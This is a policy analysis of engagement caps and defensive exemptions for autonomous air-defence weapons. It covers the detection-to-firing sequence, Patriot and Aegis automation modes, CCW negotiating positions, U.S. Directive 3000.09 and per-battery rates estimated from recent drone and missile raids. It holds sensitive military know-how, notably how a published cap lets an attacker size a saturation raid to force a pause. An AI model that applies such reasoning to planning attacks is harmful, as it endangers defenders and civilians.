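# Defensive exemptions from limits on autonomous weapons, and the problem of saturation attacks

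## What an engagement cap is and why air defence strains it

An autonomous weapon system is a weapon that, once activated, selects and engages targets without further human intervention. Armed forces have used such weapons for decades, largely for air defence. Phalanx is a radar-guided gun that warships carry against missiles that have got past every other defence. Patriot is the U.S. Army's main air and missile defence system. According to CSIS's *Patriot*, a typical battery has one radar, one control station and several launchers. Aegis connects the radar, computers and weapons of U.S. Navy cruisers and destroyers. ARI's *Hands on the Trigger* (2026) points out that all three can, under defined conditions, select and engage targets without a person pulling the trigger for each shot. Any general limit on autonomous weapons therefore applies to air defence too.

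The worry behind such a limit is that if two states field systems that react to each other in fractions of a second, an exchange of fire could grow into a war that neither government chose before anyone had time to stop it. Writers often compare this to the stock market's "flash crash" of 6 May 2010. In the Center for Ethics and the Rule of Law's *Preventing a flash war*, Kyle Brown, Julian Gould and Jesse Hamilton recount how a large sale of futures contracts set off rapid trading between algorithms, and the Dow Jones index fell by about 9 percent in minutes. Markets responded by adding circuit breakers for individual stocks, which halt trading when a price moves too fast. Paul Scharre warned in Foreign Policy (2018) that battlefields have no circuit breakers and that a "flash war" would be far worse than a crash. Even the U.S. National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, which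 favoured autonomous weapons, conceded in a passage quoted by Klare (2023), in *Assessing the Dangers*, that their unchecked use risks "unintended conflict escalation and crisis instability". These arguments rest on analogy, and none of these writers can point to a flash war that has happened. Defense One (2015) recommended keeping a person in the loop as a "human circuit breaker", but Brown, Gould and Hamilton note that investors who sold in alarm made the 2010 crash worse, so the analogy also casts some doubt on human oversight.

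An engagement cap limits how many engagements an autonomous weapon may carry out, in total or per unit of time, before a person must approve more. It is an attempt to build into the weapon itself something like the circuit breakers that halt trading on a stock exchange. Brown, Gould and Hamilton see a difficulty in applying that model to war, because an exchange can halt all traders at once and no equivalent authority exists on a battlefield. Their own proposal would need a treaty, an agreed measure of escalation and a mechanism inside every party's weapons. A cap needs none of these. It counts only what a state's own system has done, so a state can adopt one alone, but it may then restrain only that state.

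The effect of an engagement cap depends on what counts as one engagement. Here it means one decision to use force against one target, even if that takes several shots. The U.S. Army's (2020) field manual on air and missile defence uses the word similarly, for an order to attack a designated target. Counting shots would give a different rule. In salvo fire, as the manual describes it, a unit launches two missiles at one target almost together, so a cap of ten missiles would cover only five targets. Counting bullets would be unworkable, since Phalanx fires 4,500 rounds a minute at missiles and would empty its 1,550-round magazine in about 21 seconds, by the figures in the U.S. Navy's *MK 15* fact file. The definition is harder to apply to what the Army calls shoot-look-shoot, in which the crew or the system fires, checks the result and fires again if the target survived. The second shot follows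 a fresh look and arguably a fresh decision, so whoever drafts the rule has to settle whether that makes one engagement or two.

In an invented example, a battery guards an airfield and may carry out ten engagements before an officer must approve more. It has a range of 5 kilometres, takes 5 seconds to deal with each target and, for simplicity, never misses. If four drones approach, the battery destroys them and the cap makes no difference. If sixteen arrive together at 50 metres a second, the battery has 100 seconds before they reach the airfield. Without a cap, it would destroy them all in 80 seconds. With the cap, it stops after 50 seconds, with six drones still in the air. If the officer takes 30 seconds to study the screen and approve more engagements, the battery has time for only four, and two drones become leakers, the term for incoming weapons that get past the defence. If the officer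 takes 10 seconds, the battery destroys all six.

A thirty-second pause is much less of a problem when the same cap applies to a unit of attack drones hunting vehicles across a border. Some of the vehicles may escape, but the unit can usually strike later, and the pause gives somebody a chance to ask what is going on. An intercept can't wait in the same way. This difference is the main argument for a defensive exemption, a clause that frees some or all defensive fire from a cap or a review requirement. An asymmetric cap is a rule that is strict on force directed outward and loose on the interception of incoming weapons.

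The case is strongest in a saturation attack, a raid that sends more objects at once than the defence can track, decide on or shoot at. The U.S. Army lists massed fire among an enemy's traditional tactics and expects opponents to launch more missiles than the defenders can engage. In the September 2019 raid on Saudi oil facilities, 18 drones and seven cruise missiles overwhelmed an advanced defence, according to Scientific American's *Fully Autonomous Weapons Pose Unique Dangers to Humankind*. Tracking is not always the limiting factor, since the Aegis radar can track more than 100 targets, according to the U.S. Navy's *AEGIS Weapon System* fact file. A cap further limits how many targets the defence can decide on, and if the cap is public, an attacker can work out how large a raid must be to make the defence pause.

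### From detection to firing

The order in which an air-defence system works shows most clearly where a cap interrupts it. Services name the steps differently, but the U.S. Army's version is typical.

1. Sensors, usually radars, search the sky and detect an object. At this point the system has a contact of possible military interest and nothing more.
2. The system tracks the object by recording its successive positions, which give its course and speed.
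3. The crew or the computer identifies it as friendly, hostile or unknown. The evidence includes where it is, how it moves, what signals it gives off and whether it answers an "identification friend or foe" query, a coded radio challenge. This step also covers working out what type of object it is and telling real threats from decoys.
4. The system evaluates the threat and assigns a weapon. It predicts where the object will hit and when, then pairs it with a suitable launcher or gun, and with a second sensor if the interceptor needs guidance in flight.
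5. The weapon fires. In Army usage the engagement runs from the launch or trigger pull to the impact.
6. The crew or the system assesses the result and, if the target is still coming and time allows, engages it again.

Once a weapon system has used up the engagements its cap allows, a person must decide whether to fire an assigned weapon. The time for that decision can be very short. Course slides from MIT OpenCourseWare (2004) give the total flight time of an Iraqi Al Hussein missile as six to seven minutes and that of the shorter-range Al Samoud as three to four. A Patriot crew had only the time left after detection, tracking and identification.

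A saturation attack leaves even less time for this sequence. In a heavy one, the Army's method for weapons such as the Stinger, a small missile that guides itself after launch, is to fire once at a target and turn to the next without waiting to see the result. A Patriot unit that planned two shots at a ballistic missile may give up the second to meet a more urgent threat. So defenders drop checking first, during the same raids in which a cap would require someone to stop and check.

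### What changes between modes

Crews can automate these steps one by one. CSET's *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (2024), by Lauren Kahn, Emelia Probasco and Ronnie Kinoshita, compares the options for Patriot and Aegis. On Aegis, a "doctrine" is a preset rule that the crew switches on.

| What the machine does | Patriot setting | Aegis setting | What the crew does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detects and tracks | Manual identification | Manual identification | Identifies each track and decides whether to fire |
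| Also identifies | Automatic identification mode | Identification doctrines | Decides whether to fire |
| Also picks out the threats | Semi-automatic engagement mode | Auto SM doctrine | Fires |
| Also fires | Automatic engagement mode | Auto-Special doctrine | Can halt the engagement |

The mode that Patriot crews call automatic is still supervised by an operator, who watches as the system engages by itself and can stop it. *Meaning-less Human Control* (Bode and Watts, 2021) uses a five-level scale of human control, from people deliberating over each target down to programs that select and attack targets with nobody involved. It places the automatic mode of air-defence systems at the second-lowest level, where the operator may have only a time-limited veto.

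The U.S. Navy describes Phalanx as the only deployed close-in weapon that performs every step itself, from searching for a target to checking whether it has been destroyed. Watts adds, in *Written Evidence (AIW0014)* to the UK Parliament, that once a crew has activated its automatic mode, Phalanx can detect, track and engage incoming missiles without immediate human supervision. Yet Lord Astor, answering for the British defence ministry in 2014, said that even with Phalanx a human must authorise weapons release. Both statements can be true only if switching the system on counts as the authorisation. An engagement cap can be understood as making that authorisation expire.

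John Hawley, an engineering psychologist at the U.S. Army Research Laboratory who had worked on Patriot since the late 1970s, explains in *Patriot Wars* (2017) how the Army came to rely on the system's automatic mode. The Army at first told crews not to use it. The engagement logic came from Safeguard, an earlier system for shooting down nuclear missiles at the edge of space, but Patriot worked lower down, in crowded and ambiguous airspace, and its algorithms coped badly with unusual situations. Crews switched to automatic when they faced Scud missiles in the 1991 Gulf War, because intercepting a ballistic missile is too complex and too quick for a person to take part directly.

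Hawley criticises the mode as nearly all-or-nothing, with few points at which the crew can influence what the system does. A cap would add one, but it is much less certain that a crew could use it well, since Hawley also holds that people are very poor at staying alert while monitoring a machine that seldom requires their intervention. Bode and Watts find that when a system runs at machine speed, a requirement for approval can shrink in practice to a brief chance to object. An officer could comply with the cap by approving ten more engagements in two seconds, without contributing anything to the decision. Kahn and colleagues report that the Army trained Patriot crews to trust the system while the Navy taught Aegis crews to rely on their own judgement, and both services have shot down aircraft by mistake.

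### The dilemma

The first danger is that a cap that binds defenders will get people killed. The closest thing to a trial came in Iraq in 2003. After two friendly-fire losses, the U.S. Air Force, which controlled Patriot's fire, barred the units from engaging even in self-defence without its specific approval. That was in effect a cap of zero. Hawley observes that ballistic missiles often arrive too fast for such a procedure, and that the order "took Patriot out of the fight". No more missiles came, so nobody learned how much harm the rule would have done. Brown, Gould and Hamilton accept this risk. They write that their circuit breaker might bring defenders short-term tactical defeats but would keep a skirmish from becoming a wider war. Few governments would accept that trade-off with missiles on the way to a city, and a cap protects nobody if commanders ignore it in the first serious attack.

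Exempting defence avoids that problem but creates another, because the exemption may become a way around the cap. The same hardware can serve both defence and attack. The current Phalanx can also fire on small boats, and Bode and Watts cite the Russian arms exporter's description of a similar naval gun, the AK-630M-2, as able to engage "enemy manpower and firing points on the shore". The same personnel can also contribute to both, since the U.S. Army includes nominating targets for attack operations among the planning tasks of its air defenders. Software could make defence and attack even harder to separate. Simmons-Edler, Lushenko and colleagues (2025), in *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications*, imagine a border patrol system that mistakes warning shots for an attack and returns fire. *A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial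 Intelligence* (2025) describes leaders who program defensive red lines into drone fleets, so that each automatic response crosses the other side's next line. Both scenarios are hypothetical, with no recorded case behind them. But in both, whoever programmed the system would consider every shot defensive, and a loosely worded exemption would permit them all.

Defensive fire may also escalate a conflict, even when it is truly defensive. A paper in The Forge, an Australian defence publication, gives the events of 10 February 2018 as an example. Israel shot down an armed Iranian drone that had entered its airspace from Syria, then struck the airbase it came from. Syrian missiles brought down an Israeli F-16 during that strike, and Israel responded by attacking Syrian air defences and military positions near Damascus, until Russia stepped in. This is weaker evidence against intercepts than it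 looks, because Israeli leaders chose to hit the airbase and did not have to do so after destroying the drone. The Syrian shot at a crewed aircraft is a better example of defensive fire that raised the stakes. That reading agrees with war games and surveys by Erik Lin-Greenberg, reported in the same paper, in which the loss of a drone drew milder retaliation than the loss of a crewed aircraft. Escalation seems to depend more on what a defender shoots down than on how many times it fires, which is all that a cap limits.

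Loosening the cap to protect defenders makes it more likely that force will escape the cap or that defensive fire will cause escalation, but narrowing the exemption puts defenders back at risk. Defenders are in danger if the estimate of how many engagements they need is too low, or if decoys that threaten nobody use up the cap. Force can escape the cap if counterattacks are treated as interception or offensive action is labelled self-defence. Defensive fire can cause escalation near borders, over third countries, around civilian and friendly aircraft, in response to feints, and at nuclear-related sites. Jamming, lasers and microwaves affect both defenders' safety and the risk of escalation, since they may stop some weapons without an interceptor. Choosing and testing a cap involves all three dangers. Most existing policies and proposals have put defenders first and treated defensive fire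 differently from other force.

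## Caps and defensive exemptions in existing rules

Two official texts come close to combining an engagement cap with a defensive exemption, but each has only one of the two. Diplomats in Geneva drafted a call to limit how many engagements an autonomous weapon may carry out, with no figure and no exception for defence. The U.S. Defense Department has exempted some defensive systems from a senior-level review since 2012, but its policy has never included a cap, so the exemption removes a stage of approval and does not affect how often a weapon may fire.

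### The Geneva draft of December 2025

The Geneva talks are held under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a treaty with 128 parties that restricts weapons such as mines, incendiaries and blinding lasers. Between 2024 and 2026 a group of government experts had to write "a set of elements of an instrument", without deciding whether the instrument would be a treaty. The group works by consensus, so in practice any party can block a text. Its chair, the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, revised a draft between rounds.

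The 18 December version of the *Rolling text* (2025), from the Group of Governmental Experts on lethal autonomous weapon systems (GGE on LAWS), came nearest to a cap. Its first clause covered any combination of weapons and technology that can identify, select and engage a target without a human operator intervening in those tasks, even if an operator set the target parameters beforehand. Phalanx and a Patriot battery in automatic mode both fit that description. A later line left room for changes, including "the possible exclusion of certain types of systems". A state could have used that line to seek an exemption for air defence, but the draft named no systems to exclude and gave no test for choosing them.

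The limit appears in a list of measures for human judgement and control. States should ensure that the people responsible for a weapon can anticipate and control its effects, including by restricting the scale of the operation. In the draft, scale includes the types of targets, the duration, the geographical scope and "the number of engagements that LAWS can undertake autonomously". This is much looser than a cap. The verb is "should", and nobody has to approve further engagements once the limit is reached. The draft doesn't define an engagement or give a period over which to count. It also sets no maximum, so a state could choose a limit of ten thousand engagements and still comply.

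The clause serves international humanitarian law, which protects civilians and limits the means of fighting. A cap on engagements helps because a commander can foresee the effects of ten engagements better than those of an open-ended series. Writers on flash war want caps to slow an exchange between two automated forces, but under this clause any such slowing would be a side effect.

Another clause prohibits using these weapons if their effects "in attack" cannot be anticipated and limited. The 1977 protocol to the Geneva Conventions defines attacks as acts of violence against the adversary "whether in offence or in defence", so the clause can also apply to defenders. The U.S. delegation told the group in September 2026 that any use of a lethal autonomous weapon would be an attack in this sense. On that reading, the same clauses cover shooting down a missile and bombing its launcher. The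 last measure in the list suits air defence best. It would confine a system to a defined perimeter and to military objects, a limit that a battery guarding an airfield could meet fairly easily.

### The dispute over the number

On 11 August 2026 the chair circulated suggested changes to the draft, and the number of engagements was gone. He explained why on 1 September, in a session transcribed in the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026). He wanted to streamline the text, and states did not agree that they needed the number when the paragraph already spoke of limiting scale. (Speech-recognition software produced the transcripts of these meetings, which are not official records, so anyone quoting a delegation should check the wording against its written statement.)

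Türkiye made the most specific argument for the deletion, saying that in coordinated operations with several platforms, fixing the number of engagements in advance is neither meaningful nor practicable. Denmark also welcomed the change, according to the United Nations transcript of the afternoon session. China wanted to go further and keep only the limit on types of targets, because it found limits on scale, duration and area too restrictive.

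The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes and helps develop the law of war, asked for the number to be restored and named Portugal, Ireland and Egypt among those who had made the same request that morning. It rejected the claim that the phrase was redundant, arguing that a number gives users concrete guidance on what "scale" means. Nigeria called the limit an important operational safeguard. Stop Killer Robots, a coalition of campaign groups, told the morning session that a system able to carry out unlimited engagements seemed neither lawful nor acceptable.

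Norway came closest to describing an engagement cap. It conceded that the term "scale" already covered the number of engagements, but argued that limiting them "before some kind of reauthorization is required" is a very practical way to keep a weapon's results in line with what the commander intended. The December draft had no reauthorization step.

Türkiye's objection has some merit here. If twenty launchers share tracking data and pass targets to each other, a limit of ten engagements per launcher may permit two hundred in total, while a limit of ten for the whole network may block a launcher that has not yet fired. But this is a reason to specify which unit the limit applies to, and the problem does not arise for a single battery with its own radar.

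The states also disagreed about whether the listed measures were obligatory, which matters more for a cap than the missing phrase. Israel wanted the measures introduced with "can include, where appropriate", and Australia could not support wording that required them in all circumstances. Canada did not regard them as existing or cumulative obligations. The ICRC replied that the measures were already a minimum and were general, with no threshold for area or time, and that making them optional would leave them meaningless. Under Israel's wording, a state could have chosen other measures instead of a numerical limit, even if that limit had been restored to the list.

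### Air defence and control during the operation

None of these objections to the number relied on air defence, which came up in discussion of a neighbouring paragraph on how much control people must keep once a weapon is running. Ireland had proposed requiring that people stay able to act on their judgement "throughout the operation of the system". Singapore replied that this seemed to demand constant human control, which would contradict the idea of autonomy and could not work in practice. It gave the example of an air-defence system facing threats that arrive in seconds, when a person is unlikely to have the cognitive ability to intervene meaningfully.

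Finland shared the concern for a different reason. It argued that every weapon has a point after which nobody can call off the attack, so a duty to keep control "throughout" would be impossible to meet, and it proposed cutting that wording. Norway, replying to Singapore, read the proposal more narrowly. In its reading, people must be able to act on a judgement whenever the law requires that judgement, but they need not steer the weapon continuously. Pakistan said that a commander may take all possible care and still have no means of affecting what the system does, and that the paragraph should ensure commanders have those means.

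Singapore's example is also relevant to caps, although it was aimed at something else. A limit set before the raid requires no continuous control and is consistent with what Singapore was prepared to accept. But Norway's reauthorization would be required in the middle of the raid, when Singapore doubts that anybody can contribute much. A limit high enough to cover the expected raid would avoid this conflict. Exempting interceptions would too, but no state in this exchange proposed that. Singapore asked for wording that would be feasible for every autonomous weapon, which would loosen the rules for attack drones as much as for air defence.

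Israel's objection was also general. It opposed the phrase "human judgment and control" because joining the two words could suggest that people supervise the system continuously. It preferred the chair's reversed order, "control and human judgment", and said that people can exercise judgment when they design a system, set its operating parameters, plan the mission and decide to activate it. It also opposed a clause requiring people to determine that a use complies with the law, since this might require a new decision each time. The United States took a similar position, noting that armed forces have built automated measures of control into weapons for decades. Both positions are compatible with a preset cap, which is an operating parameter, but neither supports a cap that returns the decision to an officer during an attack.

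Only Türkiye tied its position to self-defence. It wanted systems to keep enough autonomy to defend themselves when jamming or a cyberattack cuts their communications. On 4 September, shortly before the group adopted its report, Türkiye said for the record that it understood the paragraph on changes to mission parameters not to rule out autonomous functions that a person has authorised beforehand, "including for self-protection and navigation", according to the United Nations transcript. This statement is the closest to a defensive exemption in these exchanges, but it is one state's reading of the text. It covers the weapon's own protection and does not mention the people or places the weapon may be guarding.

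### The Red Cross on targets and scale

The ICRC would limit autonomous weapons mainly by the kind of target. Its *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) proposes two additions to the text. One would prohibit autonomous weapons that people trigger by their presence, or whose target profile represents people. The other would restrict the targets of the remaining weapons to "military objectives by nature", such as missiles, tanks, military radars and warships.

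The ICRC reasons that objects that are military by nature stay military. A civilian bus carrying soldiers is a lawful target only while they are aboard, and an autonomous weapon may strike it after they get off. A missile in flight remains a military target. Most air defence targets therefore fall within the class the ICRC would permit, without any special exemption for defence.

The ICRC's rule also permits attacks on the radar that guided the missile and the warship that launched it, since both are military by nature, so it does not separate interception from counterattack. The rule may also be too narrow for some defenders. Small converted drones can make up much of a raid, and a hobby drone with a grenade taped to it is arguably a civilian object that became military through its use. A drafter who adopts the ICRC's wording should say whether an armed drone of civilian make counts as military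 by nature.

The ICRC wants the number of engagements restored as one of several required limits, but it proposes no figure and expects the details to vary from case to case. It does not argue separately for a higher or lower number in defence.

### What the group adopted, and the November mandate

On 3 September the chair presented a revised draft of the report. According to the United Nations transcript, he said part of the paragraph on control measures was in essence in line with the group's 2023 report. In 2023 the states had agreed on limiting the types of targets and the duration, geographical scope and scale of an operation, but had not mentioned the number of engagements. This suggests that the revised draft kept "scale" and dropped the number of engagements. A drafter should check the final report, which the UN's disarmament office, UNODA (2026), lists as CCW/GGE.1/2026/3, before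 citing a limit on the number of engagements as agreed language.

The chair was clearer about whether defensive systems are covered. Before the adoption, he recorded that the definition depends on what a system can do, not on its design purpose or primary function. The group had considered proposals based on purpose or function but had not adopted them. A gun built solely to protect a ship therefore falls under the definition if it can select and engage targets by itself.

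The definition's one exclusion may matter in a raid. It applies when the personnel have themselves determined the specific target or "specific group of targets". The chair's example of a group was a particular formation that the personnel had identified. If an officer marks one formation of incoming drones and orders the battery to destroy it, the state could argue that people had chosen the targets. If the officer instead sets the battery to engage any drone that enters its sector, the system selects targets from a class and the definition applies. This resembles the difference between Patriot's semi-automatic and automatic modes, except that one human decision could cover sixteen drones. States may well disagree about how loose a formation can be and still count as one group.

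The group adopted its report by consensus. The chair, who had recommended stopping the clock, dated the adoption to Friday 4 September, but Human Rights Watch's *UN talks on killer robots ends with calls for negotiations growing* (2026) says the meeting ended early the next morning. Human Rights Watch, which campaigns for a treaty, welcomes the report's definition and its affirmation of human control and judgement, but considers the text heavily watered down. It says Russia and the United States, among others, insisted on changes to widely supported provisions. The final version does not mention ethical considerations, predictability, reliability, explainability or traceability. A cap depends on some of these, because a commander who knows that a system is limited to ten engagements still knows little if nobody can predict what it will engage.

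The report left the next step to the CCW's Review Conference in November. Human Rights Watch counted 76 states in favour of negotiating binding rules. Of these, 70 are parties to the convention, a majority of its members, but the convention decides by consensus. States still disagreed widely at the preparatory meeting, according to the transcript of the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*. Austria wanted a mandate to negotiate and thought another round of discussion would settle nothing. Russia saw no convincing argument for new restrictions, wanted the group to remain a forum for discussion and wanted each state to decide its own forms of human control.

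On 21 November the conference agreed to start developing international rules and gave experts two years to draft a text, according to The Science Diplomat's *U.N. advances autonomous weapons rules without committing to a treaty* (2026). Governments did not decide whether the rules will be binding. The United States had proposed a five-year path to a nonbinding agreement. Supporters of a limit on engagements can now seek one in the new text, though they will meet the same objections from Türkiye, Denmark and China.

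### U.S. Directive 3000.09

The U.S. Defense Department issued Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, in November 2012 and replaced it with a new version in January 2023. The directive requires senior officials to approve most autonomous weapons before formal development and again before fielding. Some categories are exempt from this requirement and go through the ordinary acquisition process instead. One exempt category is defensive and explicitly mentions saturation attacks.

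To qualify in 2012, a system had to meet four conditions. A person had to supervise it and be able to stop an engagement before the damage became unacceptable. It could not select humans as targets. It could be used only for local defence, to intercept "attempted time-critical or saturation attacks". And it had to be either fixed in place to protect a staffed installation or mounted on the crewed platform it protected. Phalanx on a destroyer is a clear example of a qualifying system.

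The 2023 version keeps that exemption in slightly different words and adds another for operator-supervised systems that defend deployed uncrewed vehicles and vessels.

| | 2012 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Who must approve a system that is not exempt | Two under secretaries of defense and the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff | Two under secretaries and the vice chairman |
| Permitted targets of exempt defensive systems | Anything except people | Materiel, meaning equipment |
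| What they may protect | Staffed installations and crewed platforms | The same, plus deployed remotely piloted or autonomous vehicles and vessels |
| Kind of attack | Time-critical or saturation attacks | The same for installations and crewed platforms, with no such condition for uncrewed vehicles |
| Limit on the number of engagements | None | None |

The addition changes the basis of the exemption. In 2012 every exempt defensive system protected a place or platform with people in it, and the argument for speed was that those people would otherwise die. The 2023 clause extends the exemption to the defence of uncrewed vehicles, and it does not require that losing the vehicle would endanger anyone, as losing a boat that carries a convoy's radar might. It also omits the older wording about local defence and interception, and an uncrewed vehicle can travel towards the enemy, so the clause is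 easier to abuse than the older one.

Neither version settles how to treat crewed aircraft. An aircraft is equipment, so a system that fires at one is arguably engaging materiel, but it could also kill the pilot. The ICRC's proposals leave a similar gap for warships, which are military objectives by nature but carry crews. A drafter who wants the exemption to cover only missiles and drones would have to name them.

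A separate exemption covers autonomous systems that apply non-lethal, non-kinetic force to materiel, such as some forms of jamming. It applies whether or not the systems are used for defence.

An exempt system still has to pass a legal review and testing, and its design must still allow commanders and operators to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of ...". Another general requirement, which also covers defensive systems, comes closer to a cap. Systems must complete their engagements within a time frame consistent with the commander's and operator's intentions, and the 2023 version adds geographic area and other constraints. A system that cannot do so must stop or obtain further input from the operator before it continues. This resembles the reauthorization that Norway described, except that the trigger is time and place rather than a count. But because the limit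 depends on the commander's intention, it hardly restricts a battery that the commander intends to keep firing for as long as missiles arrive.

Writers of a cap should be careful about borrowing the directive's defensive clause, which determines which officials review a weapon before the forces receive it. Rules of engagement determine what an air-defence crew may shoot at and how often. If the clause were used as an exemption from a cap, it would have to cover those decisions too, and the crew would need to know within seconds whether a raid was "time-critical" and whether the defence was still "local". The directive came under review in 2026, so a drafter should check which version is in force.

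No government appears to have published a numerical cap on autonomous engagements. Norway and Nigeria, which argued for a numerical limit in Geneva, cited none of their own. Classified rules of engagement or software settings may contain such limits, and the 2003 order that barred Patriot units from firing without approval shows that a commander can impose one at short notice. But drafters have no public figure to copy and no record of how a state arrived at one.

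## Estimating how many engagements a defence needs

There is no published cap to copy, so a drafter can start from the raids that defences have already faced. Several in 2026 reportedly involved more than a thousand drones in a day. Those totals don't by themselves justify exempting air defence altogether, because they cover whole countries over many hours, while a cap applies to one battery or network and starts to matter within minutes. A drafter needs to know how many decisions one unit faces in its worst few minutes. Governments rarely publish that number, so the drafter has to estimate it from the totals.

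### What the totals count

Romanenko's *New drone record* (2025) reports that Russia's raid of 6–7 September 2025 involved 810 drones, by the Ukrainian Air Force's updated count, and 13 missiles over sixteen and a half hours. The often-cited figure of 805 drones was an early count. Russia launched 948 drones in the 24 hours from 18:00 on 23 March 2026, according to Militarnyi's *Russia Launched Record 948 Drones at Ukraine in a Single Day* (2026). Of these, 556 came in a nine-hour daytime wave, according to the figures in Interfax-Ukraine's *Russia launches record 948 drones at Ukraine in 24 hours* (2026).

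Published totals for the attack of 13–14 May 2026 range from 1,428 to more than 1,600, but they are consistent once differences in the hours covered and the inclusion of missiles are taken into account. The air force counted 139 drones before 08:00 on 13 May, then 753 until 18:30, then 675 drones and 56 missiles overnight. The second and third counts add up to 1,428 drones in 24 hours, the figure in The Insider's *Russian forces launch record 1,400 drones at Ukraine over 24 hours*. Adding the missiles gives the 1,484 in Kyiv Post's *Russia Hits Ukraine With Record 1,400+ Drones Amid Renewed Peace Push*. Adding the 139 early drones instead gives 1,567, the total in *Mutual escalation of air strikes* (2026) by the Polish research institute OSW. The largest figure, in UNITED24 Media's *Russia Bombards Ukraine With 1,600 Drones and Missiles for 30 Hours Straight* (2026), includes all the drones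 and missiles over 30 hours. For a one-day comparison, 1,428 is best, although two of the reporting periods overlap by half an hour, so a few drones may be counted twice.

Russia's defence ministry publishes only the number of drones it says it has shot down, as Meduza's *Ukraine sends 992 drones at Russia in a single day* points out, so outsiders can't tell how many Ukraine launched. The ministry's overnight count normally covers 22:00 to 07:00 Moscow time, according to Europe Sun's *Russia stops record number of Ukrainian drones overnight*, reposted from the Russian state outlet RT. The record is 1,336 drones, set on 16 November 2026. A Reuters report in The Jerusalem Post, *Ukraine unleashes record drone barrage on Russia, damages Crimea bridge*, gives this as an overnight total, but *Российские средства ПВО отразили самый массовый ночной налет дронов ВСУ* (2026), from the ministry's television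 channel Zvezda, describes a night raid and then gives 1,336 as the total for a full day. The Reuters report puts the previous record, from 29 October, at 1,254, while The Moscow Times' *Russian Military Intercepts Record 1.2K Ukrainian Drones Overnight* (2026) puts it at 1,214.

*Russia uses 8,836 kamikaze drones against Ukraine in 24 hours* (Katola, 2026) reports a far larger number than the raid totals. That number almost certainly includes the kind of short-range drones that both armies fly at the front, so a drafter shouldn't compare it with the raid totals.

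Janes lists 170 drones, 30 cruise missiles and 120 ballistic missiles in Iran's attack on Israel in April 2024, and Axios' *How Israel's high-tech defenses beat back Iran's drone and missile barrage* (2024) says the attack lasted about five hours. On 1 October 2024 Iran fired only ballistic missiles. The Israeli military counted 181, fired in about 30 minutes according to RBC-Ukraine's *Fiasco of missile program* and 45 minutes according to Modern War Institute's *Iran's October Surprise*. Iran attacked Israel again over twelve days in June 2025, but a total for the whole campaign would reveal little about any single salvo. The same problem affects the first day of Iran's attacks on the United Arab Emirates, 28 February 2026, because Binnie (2026), in *Iran conflict 2026*, reports the numbers but no times.

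| Raid | Objects reported | Counting period | Area | Reported stopped | Who reports it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Iran on Israel, 13–14 April 2024 | 170 drones, 150 missiles | About 5 hours | Israel and the airspace on the way | 99% | Israeli military, via Janes |
| Iran on Israel, 1 October 2024 | 181 ballistic missiles | 30 to 45 minutes | Israel | A "majority" | Israeli military, via RBC-Ukraine and Janes |
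| Russia on Ukraine, 6–7 September 2025 | 810 drones, 13 missiles | 16.5 hours | Ukraine, with hits in 33 places | 747 drones (92%), 4 missiles | Ukrainian Air Force, via Romanenko |
| Iran on the UAE, 28 February 2026 | 137 ballistic missiles, 209 drones | One day, hours unknown | UAE | 132 missiles (96%), 195 drones (93%) | UAE defence ministry, via Binnie |
| Russia on Ukraine, 23–24 March 2026 | 948 drones, 34 missiles | 24 hours | Ukraine | 906 drones (96%), 25 missiles | Ukrainian Air Force, via Interfax-Ukraine |
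| Russia on Ukraine, 13–14 May 2026 | 1,428 drones, 56 missiles | 24 hours | Almost every region of Ukraine | 1,362 drones (95%), 41 missiles | Ukrainian Air Force, via The Insider |
| Ukraine on Russia, 16 November 2026 | Unknown | One night, hours unknown | 16 regions of Russia and Crimea | 1,336 drones, share unknown | Russian defence ministry, via The Jerusalem Post |

The least reliable figures here are the shares of drones and missiles stopped. On 12 May 2026 Ukraine's defence minister, Mykhailo Fedorov, said around 90 percent of Russian drones were being stopped. In an interview published four days later, he said 50 to 75 percent, depending on the attack. OSW takes this as confirmation that the air force had been inflating its statistics. If that range held for the May raid, the defence stopped between 714 and 1,071 drones, well below the reported 1,362. Janes also doubts Israel's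 figure of 99 percent, since at least two missiles hit Nevatim airbase and U.S. officials said about half of the Iranian weapons failed in flight. For Russia there is only a rule of thumb, reported in ABC News' *Russia fends off swarms of Ukrainian drones a day* (2026). Thomas Withington, a researcher at the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), told the Associated Press that about 10 percent of drones generally get through. If that rate and the Russian ministry's count are both accurate, Ukraine launched nearly 1,500 drones on 16 November.

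### From totals to rates

If N objects arrive over T minutes and k batteries share them evenly, each battery faces N/(kT) decisions a minute, or one every 60kT/N seconds. Setting k to 1 gives the rate for a whole country.

| Raid or wave | Period used | Objects a minute, nationwide | Average gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Russia on Ukraine, 6–7 September 2025 | 16.5 hours | 0.8 | 72 seconds |
| Russia on Ukraine, 24 March 2026, daytime | 9 hours | 1.0 | 58 seconds |
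| Iran on Israel, April 2024 | 5 hours | 1.1 | 56 seconds |
| Russia on Ukraine, 13 May 2026, daytime | 10.5 hours | 1.2 | 50 seconds |
| Ukraine on Russia, 16 November 2026 | 10 hours, assumed | 2.2 | 27 seconds |
| Iran on Israel, 1 October 2024 | 30 to 45 minutes | 4 to 6 | 10 to 15 seconds |

The drone raids look much less overwhelming in this form. If just ten air-defence batteries shared 1,336 drones evenly over ten hours, each would face one every four and a half minutes, and Russia has far more than ten. At that rate, an officer could study and approve each engagement separately. If Zvezda's figure of a full day is correct, the rate falls by more than half.

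Attackers do not spread their weapons evenly. Suppose 200 missiles arrive in 15 minutes against ten batteries. An even split gives each battery 20 missiles and 45 seconds per decision. If 60 percent of the missiles head for the area that one battery covers, the national rate is the same, but that battery faces 120 missiles and has 7.5 seconds for each, while the other nine have more than a minute and a half.

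Bunching in time has the same effect. Moscow's mayor said about 600 drones headed for the city on 16 November and 191 came down on the approach to it, according to ABC News' *Ukraine fires 1,336 drones into Russia in one of war's largest attacks* (2026). He did not say when they arrived, and the published figures are compatible with both an even spread and a cluster. If twenty units had shared the 191 evenly over five hours, each would have faced one about every half-hour. If 40 of the drones had come within ten minutes along a route that only two units covered, each unit would have had 30 seconds per drone.

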